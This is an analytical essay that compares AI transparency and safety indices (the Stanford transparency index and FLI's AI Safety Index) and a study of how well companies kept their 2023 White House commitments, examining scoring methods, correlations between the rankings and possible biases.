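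The same test over two years gives a worse result. Using the six companies' 2023 scores to forecast their 2025 scores would have produced an average error of 19.2 points. Predicting the group's 2023 average of 35.8 for every company would have been more accurate, with an average error of 9.1 points.

Meta and Mistral account for much of the weakness in the correlation between 2024 and 2025 scores, which rises from 0.40 to 0.79 without them. The higher figure is not good evidence that the index forecasts well, because only someone who already knew the 2025 results could have chosen those two to leave out. In 2024 Meta ranked third of the nine companies and Mistral fifth, and their scores gave no reason to expect that they would fall to the bottom.

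### New models or new priorities

The change in questions cannot explain why companies' scores moved in opposite directions. In 2024, IBM and Meta were four points apart. A year later, both wrote reports answering the same new questions, and IBM finished 64 points ahead. The new questions may have suited IBM better than Meta, but IBM gained points and Meta lost points in all three domains.

A change of model explains more. The index scores a company's flagship model, and companies replace their flagships often. Mistral was scored on the open Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025, and its upstream score fell by 15 points to zero. Meta had described Llama 2 in a long technical report, but Stanford HAI points out that it published none for Llama 4. A low score in one year may reflect one badly documented release. These changes of model do not excuse the companies, however, because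 Mistral decided to close its flagship and Meta decided not to write a report.

Wan and colleagues attribute the differences in disclosure mainly to companies' priorities. In every large group of upstream questions, at least one company earned no points while another earned 90% or more, so they conclude that market conditions neither force companies to disclose nor prevent them from doing so. They add that AI has changed from a research field into a commercial market, which would explain why even AI21 Labs, one of the leaders, withdrew some of its figures.

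This account fits the scores but has little independent support, because the main evidence that a company prioritizes transparency is its high score on the index. The account also doesn't help with forecasting unless a change in priorities can be detected before the next edition is published.

Some companies explained why they did not disclose information, and their explanations suggest deliberate choices. Anthropic's entry lists the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google gave reasons for some of these, saying, for example, that competitors could combine figures for computing power with other details to work out its methods. In earlier editions, companies had often left such questions blank. An explained refusal earns no point, but it gives readers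 more information than a blank answer.

### Business customers

The four developers that sell to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, more than twice the average of the others. If they scored higher because business customers demand information, the same developers should also have led in the earlier editions. They led by about seven points in 2024 but were far behind in 2023.

| Edition | Developers that sell to businesses | Other developers |
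|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.5 (2 companies) | 44.5 (4) |
| 2024 | 59.0 (4) | 52.4 (5) |
| 2025 (the same nine companies) | 68.0 (4) | 34.2 (5) |

These averages apply the 2025 classification to all three years. Of the six companies included in every edition, AI21 Labs and Amazon scored lowest in 2023, so a forecast based on the business-customer theory would have got the order backwards. One possible reason, which the scores fit but don't prove, is that suppliers to businesses answer customers' questions privately. The researchers could not see those answers when they searched public sources in 2023, but the companies could easily include them in the reports the researchers requested in 2024.

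The 2025 gap may also be partly due to which companies took part. All four business-focused developers in the index volunteered to write reports. The companies that the researchers scored without reports all have consumer apps, so a business-focused developer with little to disclose could stay out of the index by declining to write one. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

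These developers also benefit from the rule that gives some points for naming whoever holds a missing figure. IBM and Writer both said they do not know in detail how their customers use their models. Writer earned all five points for usage data, although no company in the index published detailed figures on the amount of usage. Anthropic, which published an analysis of a million conversations with its models, earned three. Writer's answers were honest and met the standard, but a reader would learn more about how people use AI models from Anthropic's.

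### Effort

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1 points in 2025, and the others averaged 25.0. Much of that 29-point gap overlaps with the gap between business-focused developers and the rest.

| | Company wrote the report | Researchers wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to businesses | 68.0 (4 companies) | No companies |
| Sells to consumers or both | 35.7 (3) | 25.0 (6) |

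The type of customer seems to matter more than who wrote the report. Companies with consumer apps scored 11 points higher if they wrote their own reports, but they were still 32 points behind business-focused companies that did the same. However, the 11-point gap is based on three reports by Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the 32-point gap depends on high scores from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon, the fourth business-focused developer, scored two points less than Google.

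Writing its own report helps a company's score most on upstream questions. On 59% of them, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of model questions and 22% of downstream questions. Some upstream questions, such as how a company organises the staff who build its model, concern information that companies rarely publish until someone asks for it. A low upstream score for Mistral or xAI is therefore partly due to the company not writing its own report.

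The quality of companies' effort also varies. In 2025 the researchers gave companies a sample answer to each question for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM followed the sample's format. IBM also put its test results in the report itself, where other companies might have pointed to a technical paper. These choices help readers, and they are also what a company would do to prepare for scoring. Anthropic wrote no report but engaged at length with the researchers after receiving its draft scores. It came fourth, ahead of four large companies that had written reports.

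IBM's score also raises a question about independence because the Stanford centre and institute that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. One of the paper's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose all this, and say that the partnerships did not affect the results and that the scores were final before the move. The companies' answers and the reasons for each score are public, so readers can check the scoring themselves.

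### Data, computing power and safety

A reader interested in safety may object that the index gives too much weight to data and computing power, which supply 29 of the 100 points, while the groups of questions on risks and mitigations supply ten. In practice the imbalance is even larger, because a subject influences a ranking only where companies differ, and they differ most in the upstream domain. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around their average, is 9.9 points in that domain and 6.2 in the model domain, although the two have similar numbers of questions.

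Readers can use the published results for each group of questions to test how much the weighting matters. Four groups, with 22 indicators in total, deal mainly with safety: risks, mitigations, monitoring after release, and protections for those who build on the model.

| Company | Safety indicators (of 22) | All other indicators (of 78) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 21 | 74 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 18 |
| AI21 Labs | 16 | 50 |
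| Anthropic | 16 | 30 |
| Writer | 15 | 57 |
| Amazon | 14 | 25 |
| Google | 11 | 30 |
| Mistral | 8 | 10 |
| Meta | 7 | 24 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 30 |
| Midjourney | 2 | 12 |
| xAI | 2 | 12 |

Scores on safety and on other subjects have a rank correlation of 0.56, so a company that discloses a lot about other subjects tends to disclose a lot about safety, but there are large exceptions. OpenAI is seventh overall but second on safety questions, which supply almost half of its points. DeepSeek matches Anthropic and Google on other subjects but earns only two points for safety. The advantage of selling to businesses also looks smaller on safety questions. OpenAI and Anthropic do about as well as Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, and only IBM is clearly ahead.

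The choice of the 22 indicators is debatable. The monitoring group includes a question about how users can send feedback, which is only loosely related to safety, while the question about risk thresholds belongs to another group and is not counted here. Moving a few questions would reorder the companies in second through sixth place, which are within three points of each other, but it would not lift DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney or xAI into the upper half.

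One point per question is a defensible weighting, because the index covers a model's whole supply chain and people other than safety researchers rely on it. Authors want to know whether a company trained on their books, and economists want to know what a model costs to build. Training data also matters for safety, since it may contain the questions used in safety tests. Any other set of weights would also be a judgement, and a less obvious one. The objection therefore applies more to readers who treat the total as a measure of openness about safety than to the index itself. The results for each group of questions are a better measure of that openness.

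### Scores that change what they measure

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index, along with other interventions, with driving improvements in transparency. In that edition, the average company made new information public on 16.6 indicators. If each of those indicators had earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41 rather than 58, and 41 is only four points above the 2023 average. About half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from new information.

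The new disclosures were mainly about three subjects. Several companies said they did not use human labour to create training data. Others gave figures for computing power and hardware for the first time, or explained how they enforce their usage policies. This information was new to the public, but the 2024 scores overstated how much companies disclose without being asked.

The 2023 scores recorded only what researchers could find, so they missed anything else companies would have been willing to disclose. The rise in scores from 37 to 58 therefore reflects changes in both method and company behaviour, and the index has no comparison group of similar companies that were not questioned. It can show that companies published new answers in their reports, but not whether they became more open elsewhere.

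Wan and colleagues say the index also led some companies in 2025 to disclose for the first time how they protect their models from theft. But the researchers can prompt only the companies that cooperate. In 2024, 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report, and in 2025 only 30% did, according to Stanford CRFM. The average for 2025 therefore includes fewer prompted answers than the average for 2024, which is another reason the two do not measure quite the same thing.

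Companies may later stop disclosing information that they once gave on request. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025 it again wrote its own report, and its score gained more from the response phase than any other company's. But it omitted all three figures and wrote instead that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes.

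## The AI Safety Index and how far it agrees with the transparency index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the transparency index rank the companies they both cover in a similar order. This is weak evidence that a good safety grade is a sign of good disclosure, partly because the safety grades already include credit for signing pledges.

### From evidence to a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their models, using a public leaderboard as of 11 April 2026. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek, although the company's best model was then outside the top ten. The nine companies do not include IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the top three in the transparency index.

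The institute's staff sent each company a 34-question survey on 20 April, and gathered public documents and news reports until 3 June. They sorted this evidence by indicator into grading sheets. One indicator covers whether a company has run controlled experiments on how much its AI helps people cause harm. The sheets also summarise the relevant Chinese, European and US state rules, so reviewers can judge companies against the laws that apply to them.

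Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, each covering only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, using a written scale that defines the letters. They did not grade the indicators separately, and each reviewer decided how much weight an indicator deserved. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall score.

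Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has. Existential Safety has four indicators and Current Harms has nine, so an Existential Safety indicator counts, on average, more than twice as much as a Current Harms indicator.

Readers can't check these judgements as closely as those in the transparency index. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D. The safety index also has no figure for how often its reviewers agreed, which the transparency index provides for its two scorers.

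### The Summer 2026 grades

The total uses the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus raises or lowers the grade by about a third of a point.

| Company | Total | Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
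| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
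| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute seems to round its letter grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it counts as a C+. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, although one passage of the full report gives it a C+. Every score below 0.7 is an F, so xAI and Mistral both get an F although xAI's score is almost twice Mistral's.

The series began in November 2024 with six companies and had grown to eight by the Winter 2025 edition. No company got above a C+ in either of the last two editions. Between those editions, Meta's grade rose, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. The grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same.

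If the institute rounded the same way in Winter 2025, OpenAI could have lost as little as 0.02 points, and Meta could have gained as little as 0.03. xAI and DeepSeek had larger falls, of at least 0.35 and 0.53 points respectively.

The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and military use. According to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), grades in that domain had already fallen in Winter 2025, in large part because of incidents involving ChatGPT. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Its lower grade may therefore reflect worse conduct, new questions or less information.

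The Future of Life Institute aims to publish two editions of the AI Safety Index a year, but on 2 December 2026 its home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition as the current one.

### Pledges inside the scores

Five of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain track whether a company takes part in voluntary initiatives. These are reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, and an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

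A company can therefore raise its grade for information sharing by signing a pledge, so any correlation between signing and better grades is partly circular. This is less of a problem for the Hiroshima reports and the survey, because the answers are published and taking part is itself a form of disclosure, whereas the public learns nothing new about a model when a company signs the EU code or the Seoul commitments.

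The grading sheets allow a rough check of how much this matters. Two other indicators in the domain concern documents that anyone can look up: the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to its deployed model, and the behaviour specification, which sets out how the company wants the model to act.

| Company | Hiroshima report | EU code | Seoul commitments | Survey | Superintelligence letter | Documents published | Information Sharing |
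|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some staff | Both | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some staff | Specification | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some staff | Neither | B- |
| Meta | No | Declined | Yes | Yes | No | Neither | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | No stance | Yes | Yes | Chief executive | Neither | D |
| xAI | No | One chapter | Yes | No | No | Prompts | D |
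| Alibaba Cloud | No | No stance | No | No | No | Neither | D |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Neither | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No stance | No | No | No | Neither | D- |

Google DeepMind's grade seems the clearest example of one that pledges may have raised. The company publishes neither document, yet it has the same B- as OpenAI, whose specification is about 28,000 words long. Meta also publishes neither and has a D+. Unlike Meta, Google filed a Hiroshima report and signed the EU code. But DeepMind's leaders also speak about extreme risks more often than Meta's do, and Google has published a detailed report on how criminals and state-backed groups misuse its models, so the pledges may not explain the difference in grades.

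The lower half of the table suggests the opposite. Mistral signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments but got the same D- as DeepSeek, which signed neither. Alibaba Cloud did none of the five things and published neither document, yet got a D. Reviewers apparently gave signatures little weight when a company had nothing else to show.

Counting the signals gives a similar result. Each signal counts as one point, except that xAI's single chapter of the EU code counts as half a point and letters signed only by staff count as zero. Across the nine companies, the total has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the Information Sharing grade, where companies with the same grade share the average of their ranks. The correlation with the Risk Assessment grade, which doesn't include any of the five indicators, is almost the same at 0.78, so direct credit for signing can't be the whole explanation.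 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign most things and also get the best grades. Among the other six companies, the correlation between signals and the Information Sharing grade drops to 0.29.

A missing signature may be weak evidence that a Chinese company is unwilling to disclose. The institute notes in its sheets that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, which helps to explain why they filed no Hiroshima report. It also suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels.

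The Future of Life Institute says that the four companies with no published framework also gained some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". This benefit is not visible in the grades. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, got a D- and an F respectively, the same grades as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign. The institute attributes the two D- grades to dedicated safety teams.

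The pledges make the Information Sharing grade a poor test of whether signatories disclose more, but they have a limited effect on the total score. If reviewers gave all ten of the domain's indicators equal weight, the five voluntary ones would make up half of the domain score, or a twelfth of the total. Leaving out the domain does not change the order of the eight companies that also appear in the transparency index, whatever exact scores the letter grades represent.

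The domain is also an imperfect measure of disclosure because it grades other behavior too. To get an A, a company must publish detailed information that others can verify, cooperate with outside evaluations, and lobby for stronger safety standards, so a company that published everything but fought every safety bill would not meet the criteria.

### Why the institute distrusts stated commitments

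The institute's finding that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice rests on evidence about three companies.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change. Google belongs to a trade association that opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill on the safety of advanced AI, and Google DeepMind itself opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. One reviewer called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

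Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US senators in 2023 for federal licensing and external audits. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped set up a political fund that has raised more than $125 million to oppose rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group, and it endorsed the Illinois bill.

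Elon Musk supported SB 1047 as an individual and told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all," but his company, xAI, took no public position on the Illinois bill or two other state safety laws. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one the institute drew, because it compares speeches with lobbying, whereas a commitment is a promise to do something specific. The evidence on lobbying is also not entirely consistent. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the grading sheet lists no public stance by OpenAI on that bill. It does list a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align with federal and global rules.

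Other parts of the Future of Life Institute's report offer better support. Meta has a reasonably good whistleblowing policy, yet it obtained a ruling that bars a former director from promoting her critical memoir, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their whistleblowing policies. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause development, and two signatories of the Seoul commitments have published no safety framework.

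These are failures of conduct, and outsiders know about most of them because someone disclosed them. For example, Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in a published policy, yet has the highest grade for information sharing.

### Silence and candour

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies control what they publish, its reviewers find it hard to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. The institute left out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely publish anything about them. It also warns that focusing on practices it can document may undervalue a company's safety culture.

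Reviewers differed in how they treated a lack of public information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. All three got an F. The grade means reviewers saw no credible system of accountability, but a company with an undisclosed system would have looked the same to them.

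Disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use of its models, and it said that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use. The recommendation is sensible, but eight companies that disclosed nothing on the subject avoided that criticism, and companies might respond by disclosing less in next year's survey.

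Current Harms depends less on what companies say because it includes four sets of benchmark results from outside researchers. The institute treats those results as a minimum. They cannot measure harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots, which reviewers had to judge from lawsuits and press reports.

### A grader with a cause

The institute campaigns on the subject it grades, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when it released the Summer 2026 grades that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. The open letter on superintelligence is the institute's own, so two of the ten Information Sharing indicators record whether a company cooperates with the institute. A third covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, which the institute also tries to influence.

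The institute's description of its method partly answers this objection. Staff collect the evidence, but outside reviewers assign every grade, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Staff apply the same search rules to every company and prefer companies' own documents to press reports. Reviewers grade against fixed standards instead of ranking companies against each other. The evidence is public, so readers can judge the grades for themselves.

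Reviewers with no financial ties to a company can still have prior views on the issue. One reviewer founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and another, Stuart Russell, has warned publicly about loss of control for years. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot test whether the most worried reviewers graded most harshly.

A panel worried about AI in general would probably mark every company down, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. The ranking would be distorted if reviewers punished companies for disagreeing with them. The obvious candidate is Mistral, which came last and whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics". But Mistral also did badly on outside safety benchmarks, and the transparency index, produced by people who run no campaign like the institute's, placed it seventh of the eight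 companies that both indices cover. Agreeing with the institute did not visibly help Z.ai either, since its chief executive signed the letter on superintelligence and the company got the same D for information sharing as Alibaba Cloud.

The Future of Life Institute openly wants to change companies' behaviour, and its two-page summary gives reputational pressure as one purpose of the grades. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions at companies, and he took the number of responses as a sign that they care. If he is right, the safety index, like the transparency index, prompts some of the disclosure it measures.

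### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is a smaller project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses in technical detail how leading AI companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. He also runs AI Safety Claims, which tracks what companies claim about the safety of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated both sites in September 2025, so neither covers models released in 2026.

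AI Lab Watch can't serve as an independent check on the safety index because the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research for the Existential Safety domain, adding later papers and companies missing from the list. The Safety Frameworks domain uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' frameworks. Shared evidence could therefore explain any agreement between these raters and the institute.

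The transparency index is a better comparison because different people built it for a different purpose. The two indexes are not completely separate, though, because two of the benchmarks in Current Harms come from the Stanford centre that houses the transparency index. Those benchmarks test how models behave, not disclosure.

### Eight companies, two rankings

Eight companies have both a Summer 2026 safety grade and a 2025 transparency score. Z.ai has no transparency score. The transparency index covers Google as a whole, while the institute grades Google DeepMind.

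| Company | Safety score | Rank | Transparency score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

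The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(8 × 63) = 0.79. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. This agreement is much stronger than that between the transparency index and its own earlier editions.

Most of the agreement between the two indices comes from the top three companies. Both place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five, but the rank correlation among those five is only 0.2. A company's transparency score therefore predicts fairly well whether it is in the top three on the Safety Index, but is of little help in predicting its rank among the rest.

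DeepSeek accounts for half of the total disagreement between the two indexes. It earned almost all its transparency points on subjects other than safety. Ranking the companies only on the transparency index's 22 safety indicators brings DeepSeek into line with its safety grade, but Mistral then rises to fourth despite being last on the AI Safety Index. The correlation falls slightly, to 0.71.

The transparency scores correlate more strongly with the grades for Current Harms, the domain with the outside benchmarks (0.91), than with those for Information Sharing (0.75). If the two indices agreed because both measure disclosure, the correlation with Information Sharing should be the highest. The gap may be due to chance, since there are only eight companies and many tied grades, but it suggests that the indices share a general ordering of companies more than a common measure of openness.

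### Agreement without a forecast

Wan and colleagues scored the transparency of models such as Claude 4 and o3 in 2025. The institute's reviewers looked at those models' successors, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in June 2026. This order may make the transparency scores appear to have predicted the safety grades.

To forecast something new, the transparency scores would have to add information that the safety grades of the time lacked. The Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index came out in the same month as the transparency scores. Seven companies appear in that edition, the Summer 2026 edition and the transparency index. For those seven, the transparency ranking has a correlation of 0.75 with the Summer 2026 safety ranking. Its correlation with the Winter 2025 ranking is either 0.71 or 0.75, because the published letter grades and places don't settle the order of Meta and DeepSeek.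 The transparency scores therefore matched the two editions about equally well, and the same three companies led both editions.

The two groups of graders also read many of the same kinds of documents, so a detailed system card can raise a company's score on both indices. The indices could therefore agree because of disclosure alone, even if safety practices at the eight companies were identical.

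The comparison also does not test whether a good safety grade predicts better disclosure, because it shows only that higher 2025 transparency scores go with higher 2026 safety grades. To test that, researchers would need to compare the Summer 2026 grades with transparency scores collected afterwards, which do not exist yet.

The missing companies may affect the correlation even more than the dates do. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored far higher for transparency than all eight companies in the table, but have no safety grade. The correlation across all 11 companies would rise to 0.92 if the institute's reviewers ranked these three first, second and third, but would fall to −0.28 if they ranked them below Mistral in the same order.

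## The White House commitments of 2023 and what companies did

Both indices grade companies against standards that outsiders wrote. The White House commitments of 2023 make it possible to test whether companies meet a standard they agreed to themselves.

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises and said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

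The July commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore release a new flagship model without having to publish a report on it. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments.

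| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming), with staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% | 1 |
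| Report publicly on capabilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society, including bias and privacy | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges, and educate workers and citizens | 3 | 35% | 5 |

Only the sixth commitment is a promise to publish anything about a model. A company could fulfill the other seven without telling the public, but Wang and colleagues could give credit only for actions that were publicly documented.

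### How the researchers scored a promise

The White House text does not state what a company has to do to keep each promise. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and wrote criteria for meeting them. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran an automated web search for each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and read the sources it returned.

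One indicator comes from the seventh promise, "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. A company earned the point if it explicitly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had authority to address risks or adequate resources. Two researchers independently scored every company, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. If they disagreed, all four authors discussed the case and settled the score.

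Only Google and Inflection earned this point. Their documents showed that trust and safety staff assessed models before launch and could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI did not earn it because the researchers found no document showing that its team had any authority, though the team may have had some.

Scores for vaguer promises depend more on how the researchers interpret them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise, and they question whether such broad promises mean much.

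The two scorers initially agreed in 75.6% of cases, compared with 89.4% for the 2025 transparency index. They disagreed in the other 117 cases, or about seven per company on a 30-point scale, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

### The three waves

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), Apple came last with four (13%), and the average was 52%.

| Company | Signed | All indicators (of 30) | Public reporting (of 7) |
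|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 5 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 7 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 6 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 5 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 6 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 5 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 6 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 6 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 14 | 4 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 5 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 3 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 3 |
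| Palantir | September 2023 | 11 | 3 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 11 | 3 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 1 |

In one passage, Wang and colleagues give Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 83.3% each, and Google 80%. The table instead uses their indicator-by-indicator results, because only those produce their published averages.

First-wave companies scored 69.0% on average and second-wave companies 42.5%. Extra time is unlikely to explain the gap, since both waves had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation for Apple, which had about five months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. This is plausible, since a company such as Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models, has fewer models to test or protect. All the first-wave companies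 except Inflection were also members of the Frontier Model Forum, which had only those six members at the time, so these scores cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of membership.

The gap between the waves is 15 percentage points on public reporting (76% against 61%), compared with 27 on the total score. IBM and Nvidia did better on this promise than OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Early signing therefore predicts a company's total score better than it predicts what the company reports about its models.

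Companies in the first wave did say more about the promises themselves. All seven described how they were keeping them, as did Salesforce from the second wave. Some of these companies claimed too much. Salesforce took credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public model documents as information sharing, although the researchers required something beyond public disclosure. Anthropic maintained a page that listed each of its commitments next to the actions it had taken. The researchers recommend this format but note that such a page does not prove a promise has been kept.

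Some of the points took little effort to earn. All 16 companies earned one for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Companies that make no audio or image models earned points for marking such content because they had nothing to mark. Leaving out the promise to mark content lowers the overall average from 52% to 46%.

### Model weights

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators in this area cover secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

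No company earned all three points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies, including Meta and IBM, earned none. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider-threat programme.

A score of zero here is weak evidence that a company's security is poor. Describing defences in detail can help an attacker, and some signatories train few models of their own. Meta publicly releases the weights of its Llama models, so it has little reason to guard them afterwards, although the commitment still covers them before release. But the need for secrecy cannot justify disclosing nothing on all three points, because at least one company disclosed something on each.

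By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described how they protect their model weights. Only six of the 13 had signed the White House commitments, so at least two of the eight had made no such promise. The index itself prompted some of these disclosures, so researchers' questions may have led to more disclosure than the commitments did.

### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the commitments. Their results show that signatories differ widely, but not whether signatories do better than other companies or better than they would have done without signing. The automated search also covered anything companies had done since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing before it signed.

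The seven companies in the 2025 transparency index that did not sign the commitments can serve as a rough comparison group for the six that did (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI).

| Group in the 2025 transparency index | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, total score | 47.8 (6 companies) | 34.6 (7) |
| Companies that sell to businesses, total score | 67.0 (2) | 69.0 (2) |
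| Other companies, total score | 38.3 (4) | 20.8 (5) |
| All companies, safety indicators (of 22) | 14.3 (6) | 6.7 (7) |

Signatories lead by 13 points overall, but without IBM the lead drops to about four. Signatories have no advantage among companies that sell to businesses. Among the other companies, they lead by 17 points, and the gap on safety questions is large relative to the scale. The promises were about safety, so any effect they had should appear in those questions.

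The comparison still does not isolate the effect of signing, because three of the four signatories in the third row wrote their own reports for the index and none of the five non-signatories did. Anthropic, the fourth signatory, did not write its own and scored 46, compared with 32 for the highest-scoring of the five non-signatories, but it is only one company. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are also based outside the United States and may never have had a realistic chance to sign. Writer and AI21 Labs, which did not sign, disclosed more about safety than Google or Meta.

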